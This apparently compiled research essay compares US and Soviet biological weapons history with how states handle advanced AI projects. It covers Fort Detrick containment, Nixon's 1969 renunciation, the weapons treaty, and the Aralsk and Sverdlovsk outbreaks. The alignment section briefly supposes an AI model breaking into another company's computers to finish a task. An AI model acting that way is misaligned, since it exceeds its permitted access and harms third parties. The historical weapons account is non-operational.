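# Whether great powers apply their experience with biological and other catastrophic risks to advanced AI projects

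## What the question asks and how it can be tested

For most of the past century, a few governments have run programmes in which one mistake could kill many people. The United States and the Soviet Union grew pathogens as weapons. Nine states keep nuclear warheads today, and many more run laboratories that study dangerous microbes. Some of these governments learned to look for possible catastrophes in advance, but others learned to do so late or not at all.

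*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) names three dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI): people could misuse AI models, for example to help develop new biological weapons; developers could lose control of powerful systems that pursue goals; and a shift in the balance of power could lead to military escalation. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work.

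States' experience with catastrophic risks should give them a large advantage over AI companies, none of which has had to keep a warhead safe for forty years or run a laboratory where a torn glove can kill. But that experience may not reach their AI projects, because it belongs to particular people in particular agencies and governments keep much of it secret. An engineer who spent a career on bomb safety does not normally work in the office that buys software. Officials who got through decades without a disaster may also wrongly conclude that the danger was never so great.

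Scholars often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history, and includes only those that recommend ways to govern AI or reduce its risks. That literature is mostly about what governments ought to do. How they would act if they ran an advanced AI project themselves is a separate question, and evidence on it is harder to find.

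### Who builds advanced AI, and what states do

Private companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025. Industry produced 87 of them, companies and universities together produced five, academia produced one, and two fell under "other". The count has no separate category for governments. It is also incomplete, because the research group Epoch AI compiles the underlying list by hand and a secret model would not appear in it. But private investment in AI also far exceeds government spending in the United States. The US government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while private investment came to $285.9 billion in 2025 alone.

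*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* contrasts this low level of state involvement with the state's larger role in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. The state bodies with the longest experience of catastrophic hazards therefore mostly buy and oversee AI rather than develop it.

Governments buy, test and restrict advanced AI, and they coordinate with the companies that build it. In August 2026 the US Department of Defense added Grok and ChatGPT to its GenAI.mil portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The department says up to 2 million people use the portal each week (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). Some governments test companies' models for dangerous abilities through AI safety institutes. To restrict misuse, the US Justice Department announced a task force in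 November 2026 that targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). On 3 December 2026 American officials met six companies that had signed an accord with the administration, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

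None of this amounts to a state building AGI, and public sources up to early December 2026 show no American government project with that aim. Official names can mislead because the administration now says "super intelligence" where most people say AI, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes. When the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the Super Intelligence Office, it said the mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The presidential Super Intelligence Force will coordinate policy but will not run a research laboratory, according to Financial Express.

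Outsiders can say less about China and Russia. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says that China operates models it does not release, and that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent work under significant government oversight. A state project could exist there with little public trace.

The division of labour may also change. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists large technology companies, national governments and a US-led group of allies as three possible builders of advanced AI. A state-run project already has advocates in Washington. Under such a project, the relevant conduct would be that of national-security bodies, meaning military, intelligence and nuclear-weapons agencies and the contractors who work under their direction, such as the operators of the Los Alamos laboratory.

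### Three meanings of "apply"

The most literal way for a government to apply its experience is to reuse agencies, staff and methods. The United States already does some of this. The Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, also leads the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up research. By October 2026 the programme's portfolio held 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it by July. In remarks included in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the department's under secretary, Darío Gil, said the goal was to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The parent department of the weapons laboratories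 therefore now works on AI at scale, but its productivity goal does not show whether it also applies the laboratories' safety habits to that work.

"Apply" can also mean showing the same degree of caution. A new agency with no inherited staff might be as careful with AI as the best weapons laboratory was with a bomb, and an older agency might be careless. The test is to compare the money, time or military capability a state gave up for safety in earlier dangerous programs with what it gives up in AI projects.

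The remaining sense concerns agreements between states. The model from biology is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which was agreed in 1972, took effect in 1975, and bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no system of verification, which means checking, by inspection or technical means, that parties keep an agreement. For AI, scholars more often look to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Hatz finds that most analyses of such an agency for AI also stress the obstacles: software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI develops faster than institutions respond, and no event has united governments on AI's risks as Hiroshima did on those of nuclear weapons.

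The lack of an AI treaty is weak evidence of carelessness, however, because cautious governments can also fail to agree. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear work under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw a benefit in limiting further spread. Signing a treaty is also weak evidence of caution, since a reckless government can sign and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

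### Biology as precedent and biology as danger

Biology is relevant to this question in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, states ran germ laboratories, and how they ran them may suggest how they would run an AI laboratory. Second, AI may increase the danger of biological weapons if a model helps someone make one. A government can take this danger seriously without applying its laboratory experience to AI. For example, it might forbid companies to release models that explain how to grow a pathogen, while running its own military AI project with few precautions.

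Biosafety prevents accidental infection or release, for instance by using sealed cabinets with filtered air. Biosecurity prevents theft and deliberate misuse, for instance by keeping samples in locked freezers. A laboratory can be strong in one and weak in the other, since air filters do not stop a trusted employee from stealing a vial. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly, as when researchers pass a bird-flu virus between ferrets until it spreads through the air. Such work is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, because the same result may help both a vaccine maker and an attacker. AI is also dual-use, and on a larger scale, because it has applications across the whole economy.

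AI also poses a hazard that germs do not, because an AI system can act against its makers' wishes. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. The companies that met American officials in December 2026 agreed to announce controls that monitor alignment, so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to White House wording reported by CNA. A model that broke into another company's computers to finish a task would be poorly aligned. If people noticed in time and the damage stayed small, the break-in would also be a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is real.

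### Four questions for every case

Germ laboratories, bomb tests and AI models differ so much that a general impression of "carefulness" is of little use for comparing them, but four narrower questions make a comparison possible.

1. Did anyone in the programme identify the hazard before an accident? The best evidence is a dated memorandum or calculation; a memoir from decades later is worth less. Warnings from outside count only once officials act on them. The physicist Leó Szilárd saw the danger of an atomic bomb before one existed and urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret. Katja Grace, in a study that Hatz summarises, judged his success limited or ambiguous at best.

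2. Did the state accept cost or delay to reduce the hazard? This is the test of a preemptive precaution, a costly safety measure that a state takes before the accident or attack it hopes to prevent. A second lock on a warhead qualifies if engineers fit it before anyone has tried to steal one. A rule that costs nothing to follow reveals little about priorities. Paying for safety does not guarantee less risk, either. Stafford and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, modelled a technology race and found that safety investment can raise the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

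3. Could an independent reviewer stop the work? Independent review means scrutiny by people who do not answer to the programme's managers and who can delay or stop it. Many arrangements meet half of that definition. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The auditors do not answer to the Pentagon, but they can only report. The understaffed office sits inside the department that it oversees.

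4. Did the practice carry over to another technology? Similar checklists in two agencies prove nothing, since each may have invented its own. A convincing case needs a link: the same people, the same rule, or a document that names the source. One practice that could carry over is what nuclear regulators call affirmative safety, under which a developer must demonstrate that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Scholars have recommended it for AI. A defence ministry that imposed it on its own AI laboratories, and cited the nuclear rule, would supply the link. Vocabulary travels more easily than practice. In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, borrowed a phrase from arms control to oppose a slowdown in AI, telling an audience that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as MeriTalk reported.

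The answers are more useful when considered together. If a government saw a hazard clearly but made no sacrifices to reduce it, better forecasting of AI risks would probably not change its conduct. If it made sacrifices only after people had died, its record gives some reason for hope about AI, provided that people can recover from the first serious accident.

### Limits of the evidence

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Historians of weapons programmes rely on what governments have released or what defectors and courts have revealed. A country with an active press and a declassification system will therefore appear to have had more accidents than a closed one, whatever the true numbers. AI companies are secretive too. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that several leading laboratories no longer disclose how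 much data they train on or for how long. Secrecy may also make programmes more dangerous. Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars in Hatz's review, argue that it can severely damage deliberation inside an organisation.

The cases are few, and they overlap. The same two superpowers appear in most of them, often in the same decades and under the same rivalry, so eight cases provide less evidence than eight independent ones would. Zaidi and Dafoe raise the extreme form of this problem, that the early atomic age happened only once. Toby Ord, whom Hatz also cites, adds that history offers no direct counterfactuals.

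Accidents that a precaution prevented are hard to count because they leave almost no evidence, whereas accidents that happen leave bodies, files and sometimes an inquiry. A laboratory that reports every needle-stick looks worse on paper than one that reports none, but may well be safer. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. If a programme carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, and the years are independent, it has about a 55 percent chance of getting through thirty years unharmed. At 10 percent a year, roughly one programme in 24 would still do so. Thirty quiet years are therefore compatible both with good practice and with a level of risk that hardly anyone would knowingly accept. Near misses help to distinguish the two, but only if someone recorded them and the records were released.

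Even a perfect history would not be enough to predict how governments will run AI projects. Hatz argues that differences between nuclear weapons and AI do not necessarily make the comparison less valuable, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is a persuasive defence of using history to give advice, but a forecast also depends on whether the things that made officials careful with pathogens or nuclear weapons are present in AI projects. Some may be missing, since Hatz lists the lack of global consensus on how dangerous AI is as one of the differences, and officials who doubt a danger have little reason to accept delays because of it.

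## The United States gives up biological weapons

The United States ran an offensive biological weapons programme from 1943 until November 1969, when President Richard Nixon ended it. He acted before any treaty required him to, and without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The case is therefore an obvious example of a great power acting early against a catastrophic risk, but how strongly it supports the view that great powers can do so depends on how the Army ran its laboratories and why Nixon closed the programme.

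### Germ weapons at Fort Detrick

The Army opened Camp Detrick, later Fort Detrick, in Frederick, Maryland, in 1943. Its scientists chose the germs, learned to grow them in bulk and worked out how to spread them as a mist fine enough to inhale. Workers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas later produced the agents and filled the munitions, and crews at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah tested them. By the late 1960s the US arsenal included the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia, which can kill. It also included agents meant mainly to put soldiers out of action for days or weeks, such as the bacterium that causes Q fever.

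Much of the testing took place outdoors, sometimes over people who knew nothing about it. In September 1950 a Navy ship off San Francisco sprayed *Serratia marcescens*, a supposedly harmless bacterium that the military used as a stand-in for a real weapon. Over the following months a local hospital treated eleven patients for *Serratia* infections, which were then very rare. One of them, Edward Nevin, died. Nobody proved a link, and his family later lost a lawsuit against the government. In 1966 Army testers dropped light bulbs full of another stand-in bacterium in the New York subway to see how far the trains would carry it. The Army told the Senate in 1977 that it had run 239 open-air tests between 1949 and 1969. It preferred to test live disease agents in remote places. In 1965 aircraft released tularaemia and Q fever bacteria over the Pacific, upwind of tugboats carrying monkeys.

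The staff ran the greatest risk. *Pandora's Gamble* (Hachette Book Group, 2023), a history of laboratory accidents, reports that more than 145 Detrick workers had confirmed laboratory infections between 1943 and 1950. Many spent days or weeks in hospital, and some never fully recovered, but the records for those years show no deaths. Anthrax killed the microbiologist William Boyles in 1951 and the electrician Joel Willard in 1958, and a South American haemorrhagic fever killed the animal caretaker Albert Nickel in 1964. Army medical histories record 456 infections at Detrick over the life of the programme.

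These figures exist because Army doctors looked for infections. According to the National Academies' *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research* (2011), a medical section examined everyone assigned to the germ warfare laboratories and stored blood samples, which also revealed infections without symptoms.

### Cabinets, filters and vaccines

Arnold Wedum, who came to Detrick in 1946 and directed its safety division, had his team document every way they could find for a germ to escape a laboratory. They found that even ordinary tasks, such as pulling a stopper from a bottle or emptying a pipette, can throw up droplets too small to see, and a worker who breathes them in may never know when the infection happened. Care alone was not enough, so the safety staff tried to put a physical barrier between the worker and the germ.

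The strictest barrier was a gas-tight steel cabinet. The worker stood outside and reached in through long rubber gloves sealed to the front. Fans kept the air pressure inside lower than in the room, so a leak would draw air in rather than let germs out, and the exhaust passed through fine filters. Materials left the cabinet only through a steriliser or a bath of disinfectant. Engineers also controlled the air pressure in whole rooms, so that air always flowed from cleaner areas towards more dangerous ones. The filters came from earlier wartime work on gas masks and on radioactive dust in the atomic bomb project.

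Rusnak, Kortepeter and colleagues, in *Risk of occupationally acquired illnesses from biological threat*, reviewed the programme's illness records from 1943 to 1969 and found that barriers prevented most infections with anthrax, glanders and plague, which take a relatively large dose to infect. Tularaemia was harder to stop, because a person can fall ill after inhaling as few as ten bacteria. Staff also needed vaccines against such agents, and Detrick gave them both licensed and experimental ones.

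Part of the knowledge behind those vaccines came from Operation Whitecoat, in which the Army exposed volunteer soldiers, most of them Seventh-day Adventists, to disease agents. Health.mil's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015) credits Detrick's research in those years with equipment and procedures that set the standards for laboratory biosafety. This is the military's account of its own work, but the later history of civilian laboratories supports it. In 1955 safety officers from Detrick, Pine Bluff and Dugway began holding an annual conference. They added unclassified sessions in 1957, and by the mid-1960s people from universities, hospitals and private companies were attending. The National Institutes of Health built its 1976 rules for genetic engineering around four levels of physical containment, and in 1984 federal health agencies published the four biosafety levels that laboratories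 still use.

Safety measures also helped keep the work secret. Vogel, whose University of Minnesota dissertation examines the scientists' lives under military secrecy, says Detrick's safety technologies began as a way to contain secrets. An outbreak in the town of Frederick would have revealed the work, and sick staff slowed a programme down. The Army therefore had selfish reasons to pay for containment, which probably helps explain why it did so twenty years before most civilian laboratories.

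### The review of 1969

For most of the 1960s, few people in government thought much about biological weapons. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with a participant, calls the subject "a slumbering topic" that interested the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and a few friends. Accidents with chemical weapons changed this. In March 1968, nerve agent from a test at Dugway drifted over nearby ranches, and thousands of sheep died or fell ill. Members of Congress began to ask what else the Army was doing.

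The request for a review came from the Pentagon itself. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a published list of declassified documents with summaries, makes it possible to follow the steps:

- In the spring of 1969 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, recommended an immediate review by the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, supported the idea, and an order for a study of the whole subject followed.
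- Laird told his staff to stop using the joint label "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programmes together.
- The Pentagon was late with its contribution, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October.
- Officials from several agencies discussed a draft for 90 minutes at the end of October and asked for seven changes. One was a clearer line between offensive and defensive research.
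- The final report ran to 51 pages. The National Security Council considered it on 18 November, and Nixon announced his decision on 25 November.

The options for biological weapons were to keep a full arsenal, keep only agents that disable rather than kill, continue offensive research without a stockpile, or keep only defensive research. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior officers, wanted to retain an offensive capability as a deterrent and as insurance against a surprise attack. Laird came to favour giving it up. A panel of the president's science advisers recommended ending the offensive programme and destroying the stocks, and Meselson, who knew Kissinger from Harvard, argued from outside that such weapons were unpredictable, unnecessary and dangerous to encourage. The minutes of the November meeting deal mostly with chemical weapons and tear gas, which suggests that biological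 weapons were by then the easier part of the agenda.

Nixon renounced all use of biological weapons, lethal or disabling, and limited research to defence. His written order still allowed research into offensive aspects of germs where defensive work required it. He also backed the aims of a British draft treaty and promised to send the Senate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

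The announcement did not make clear whether it covered toxins, which are poisons that living things make, such as the one that causes botulism. Toxins do not multiply in a victim as germs do, and officials disagreed about whether they were chemical or biological weapons. The *New York Times* reported the dispute. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins, but in February 1970 Nixon renounced them too, including any that chemists might synthesise without using an organism. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile.

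### Why Nixon did it

The best-supported explanation is that biological weapons offered little that nuclear weapons did not already provide. Germs take days to make people ill, the wind can carry them back over the attacker's own troops, and a commander cannot predict how many people they will kill. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president reasoning that if anyone used germs on the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons.

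Tucker, who reconstructed the administration's decisions in *A Farewell to Germs*, wrote in *Biological warfare*, a book review for Issues in Science and Technology, that Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of effort had finally produced results. The Pacific tests had given planners reason to think that a few aircraft could infect people over a very large area.

That success helps to explain the fear that cheap weapons would spread. A working germ weapon would be worth far more to a poor country than to one with thousands of nuclear warheads, and American research would show others how to make one. This fear explains why Nixon renounced the weapons in public and backed a treaty to make others do the same. If the weapons had merely been useless, he could have quietly let the budget lapse.

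Public pressure explains the timing better than it explains the choice to give up biological weapons. The sheep deaths came before Laird requested the review. In July 1969, after his request, a nerve-agent leak on Okinawa made about two dozen people ill and revealed a secret stockpile there, so the leak cannot have caused the review. Both accidents involved chemical weapons, which Nixon mostly kept, renouncing only the first use of lethal and disabling chemicals.

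Moral objection has the weakest support of the proposed main causes. Nixon used moral language in his announcement, and some of the scientists who advised him had sincere moral objections. But he exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were then using in Vietnam.

### What the treaty bans

The Geneva Protocol banned the use of biological weapons but not their manufacture, and governments at the Disarmament Conference of the 1930s tried and failed to ban production and stockpiling, according to the State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. In 1969 Britain proposed a draft that separated biological weapons from chemical ones, hoping to reach agreement faster. The Soviet Union accepted the separation in 1971, and governments signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972.

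Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The legality of a gram of anthrax therefore depends on whether it is meant for a vaccine or a weapon. The treaty does not mention research, and a defensive programme may study the same organisms as an offensive one. Other articles require states to destroy or convert existing stocks within nine months and to pass national laws. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

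The treaty has no inspections, partly because of this reliance on purpose. Paxton (2024), in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, summarises the political scientist Tristan Volpe's argument that biotechnology falls in a "dead zone" for verifiable arms control, because civilian and military users share it so thoroughly and their uses look so similar. The Soviet government had also long refused foreign inspectors, and American officials saw little reason to fight for inspections of a weapon they thought they could deter by other means. Soviet leaders then broke the treaty on a vast scale.

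Nixon seems to have thought little of the agreement. Later writers often quote him as calling it a "jackass treaty" that did not mean anything. The White House recorded his conversations, but the public logs for the day of the signing do not give his words. The Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-13* (1972) lists the treaty ceremony and its "value" among the topics he discussed with Kissinger, and the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-15* (1972) lists the treaty's "significance" among those he discussed with his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. The quotation is plausible, but only a recording or a full transcript could confirm it, and some versions omit words in the middle and may join separate remarks.

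Even if Nixon felt contempt for the negotiations, that would not mean he neglected them. A year earlier, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* had conveyed Nixon's approval to move ahead with them promptly. Nixon was to receive regular reports and to approve any change in the American position himself.

### Attempts to add inspections

In 1995 negotiators in Geneva began drafting a protocol to verify compliance with the treaty. By the spring of 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations where another state suspected a violation. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that no redrafting would make it acceptable. At the treaty's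 review conference in December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year without agreement.

The administration of George W. Bush argued that visits would not catch a determined cheater but would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The first objection is strong. UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had far stronger powers than the protocol offered, and they still needed four years to obtain an admission that Iraq had made germ weapons. Supporters of the protocol replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and more expensive. The United States also had secret biodefence work that visits might have exposed. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on some of it, including a project in which the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet.

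States have not restarted negotiations on that text. Governments regularly exchange information only through annual declarations, which many do not submit. In 2026 the treaty had 189 member states but still no independent body to inspect them (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Without routine inspections that could confirm or refute them, accusations go unresolved. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the treaty through more than 300 laboratories around the world. He offered no documents to support the charge, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026).

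A working group has been discussing ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification, before a review conference in 2027. At its August 2026 session, the group made progress on a body to follow scientific developments, but states remained divided over controls on transfers of materials and technology. Only five days of negotiation remained after that session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

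In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention and would pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how it would work. Software could compare declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images, and might find discrepancies that people miss. It could not show what is inside a closed building, and a government that refuses visits would have little reason to accept the findings of a rival's algorithm as proof. The speech still reversed the tone the United States took in 2001, since an American president was now asking for verification.

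### Foresight, cost and outside control

Detrick's safety staff recognised the hazard to workers early, though Wedum's studies began after people had fallen ill. The staff acted before any known outbreak in the surrounding town. The people who planned the city tests were less careful. They treated a bacterium as harmless and exposed hundreds of thousands of residents to it without asking them. The advisers of 1969 saw the danger of germ weapons spreading to other countries before it led to an attack.

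The United States also spent money and time on safety cabinets, filters, medical checks and vaccines for more than two decades, and in 1969 Nixon gave up a finished arsenal and the factories that made it. Both were fully preemptive precautions, although giving up the arsenal and factories was a modest sacrifice for a country with nuclear weapons.

There was almost no independent review. Wedum's division was part of the organisation it policed, and scientists without a security clearance could not see the work. Congress intervened only after the sheep had died, with a law of November 1969 that required the surgeon general to review plans for open-air tests of lethal agents in the United States. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that CIA officers had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin for years after Nixon ordered the government to destroy such stocks.

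The record on transfer is the best of the four. Detrick's methods passed into civilian laboratories through named people and regular meetings. They also reached a different technology, spaceflight, when NASA drew on Detrick's specialists and the same kind of sealed cabinet to prepare to quarantine the Apollo astronauts and their moon rocks. All these users needed to keep small particles on one side of a barrier.

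### Did the country need these weapons?

Sceptics can argue that states give up only weapons they do not need, and that Nixon's 1969 decision is therefore weak evidence of restraint. Much of the evidence supports them. Nixon abandoned the weapons that his forces were not using but kept tear gas, herbicides, a chemical stockpile and the nuclear arsenal. Paxton cites a study that found 23 states that had, or probably had, a biological weapons programme at some point since 1915. Most had abandoned it by the time they joined the treaty, so the ban largely confirmed choices that governments had already made.

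But "need" is partly a matter of opinion. The Joint Chiefs thought the country needed a germ arsenal, and the Soviet Union, which also had thousands of nuclear warheads, later enlarged its own. If "need" means only that a government chose to keep a weapon, the objection is true by definition and explains nothing. *The Biological Weapons Paradox* (Cross and Carus, 2025) treats bureaucratic factors, alongside military utility and technology, as a possible influence on which weapons states adopt. The American case fits that approach. Before 1969 the programme had grown for years without a serious review of its purpose, and the president ended it within months of such a review.

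The objection therefore identifies real limits to the precedent but does not justify dismissing it. The review was able to change what American leaders believed they needed because they already had a substitute in nuclear deterrence. A government that regarded advanced AI as essential to both its economy and its armed forces would have no such substitute, so the renunciation is weak evidence that it would stop developing it. Detrick's containment work is the more relevant precedent for a project that continues, since the Army paid for those precautions while it still wanted the weapons.

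## The Soviet biological weapons programme and its accidents

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and then built the largest germ weapons programme in history. It had a nuclear deterrent, as the United States did, and some of its officers thought germ weapons were unnecessary. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) cites a former weapons scientist who recalled that the military command considered ending the programme in the late 1960s because it was producing so little. The United States had similar doubts about germ weapons at about the same time and ended its programme.

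Outsiders know much less about the Soviet choice than about Nixon's. The documents remain secret, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Most of the evidence comes from civilian scientists, including Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992. They knew their own laboratories well but had little access to decisions at the top.

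### A civilian front

The Red Army had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. By 1972 it had institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk, and an open-air test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Its scientists had made weapons from the germs that cause anthrax, plague, tularaemia, brucellosis, Q fever, typhus and smallpox, among others. Much of this list matched the American one, but the United States had not stockpiled smallpox, which spreads easily from person to person.

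The expansion added a second, nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Officially it researched and produced medicines, and some of its factories did. *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) counts about 40 Biopreparat facilities. It estimates that some 60,000 people worked in the whole Soviet programme by the late 1980s, including those in the military institutes and parts of the health and agriculture ministries. The main scientific aim was to use genetic engineering, then a new technique, to make germs more useful as weapons than natural strains.

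It is uncertain whether Soviet leaders ordered the expansion before or after they agreed to sign the treaty. Tucker and Zilinskas wrote in 2002 that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, ordered it shortly after agreeing to sign. In his later study, Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. If the later account is right, Soviet leaders had already decided to break the ban when they signed it.

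### Why Moscow expanded the programme

Most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague interviewed considered Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the programme's most influential advocate. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up, and military money was the fastest way to do it. He supposedly said that the party leadership would refuse to pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas allows that the quotation may be apocryphal. Ovchinnikov's military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the germ programme for years and had to defend it against officers who preferred nuclear weapons.

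All the scientists interviewed who had worked in secret weapons laboratories had also attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the Americans were cheating and still developing germ weapons. The claim was hard to disprove. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could always suspect that the work had moved to universities and private companies, an arrangement close to what the Soviet Union was itself doing with Biopreparat.

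Some scientists found the briefings crude, while others probably believed them. Senior intelligence officials had access to the raw reports and, in Zilinskas's view, must have known that the American programme had ended. Belief in American cheating therefore better explains the scientists' cooperation than the leadership's decision to expand the programme. Rivalry with the United States also mattered more broadly, since Soviet commanders tended to copy any new American technology with a military use. Many scientists thought the weapons were meant for China, whose army could draw on a far larger population.

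### Smallpox at Aralsk, 1971

The research ship *Lev Berg* left the city of Aralsk on 15 July 1971 to study ecological damage to the Aral Sea and returned on 11 August. A 24-year-old fisheries scientist from the ship developed a fever and then a rash, and on 27 August her nine-year-old brother fell ill too. A doctor diagnosed hives. The Soviet Union had not had a smallpox case for ten years, and nobody in Aralsk suspected smallpox until 21 September.

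Ten people caught the disease, and two infants and a 23-year-old woman, all unvaccinated, died. Health officials ended the outbreak by vaccinating nearly 50,000 residents in less than two weeks, isolating hundreds of people and stopping almost all traffic in and out of the city. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization, although an international agreement required it to.

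Tucker and Zilinskas published the secret Soviet medical report with an analysis by Alan Zelicoff, an American physician. The Soviet officials who wrote the report thought that the scientist had probably caught smallpox ashore in one of the lake's ports, or that the virus had come overland from Afghanistan, where the disease was still common. When Zelicoff telephoned the scientist in 2002, she told him that only men had been free to leave the ship and that she had become ill after reaching home. Smallpox symptoms appear about 13 days after infection, so on her account she caught it at the end of July, when the ship was probably south of Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the wind usually blew from the north.

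Pyotr Burgasov, a general who had been the Soviet Union's chief sanitary physician, had already told a Moscow newspaper in 2001 that an army smallpox test on the island had infected a technician on a ship. He said the ship was about 15 kilometres away, inside a 40-kilometre exclusion zone. He also said he reported this to Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, and that Andropov ordered him never to mention it again.

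A field test is the most likely source, but nobody has proved it. Russia has released no record of a test, the scientist was recalling events from three decades earlier, and Burgasov wrongly claimed that everyone infected had died. Yet Burgasov had little to gain from admitting a test, and the lack of known cases along the route the virus would have taken seriously weakens the Afghan explanation. It does not rule it out, since a government that hid the outbreak at Aralsk might have hidden others.

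Zelicoff also suggested that the army had tested an unusually dangerous strain that could partly overcome the vaccine, but his evidence for this is much weaker. He compared the ten cases at Aralsk with outbreaks in India and Pakistan. Gilsdorf (2003) notes in *Commentary on the 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* that smallpox behaves differently in populations with different levels of vaccination. With so few cases, a difference of one or two would also change the result.

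### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April and May 1979, people died of anthrax in the south of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), an industrial city of 1.2 million. One of the army's microbiology institutes was in the city, in a walled district called Compound 19.

Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. In 1988 Soviet physicians presented this account in the United States, describing 96 cases and 64 deaths. They said all the dead had intestinal anthrax from eating infected animals. The story was believable because anthrax had existed among the region's livestock since before 1917, and animals south of the city had died of it in the spring of the outbreak. Matthew Meselson, who had advised against germ weapons in 1969, heard the presentation and thought the case plausible but incomplete.

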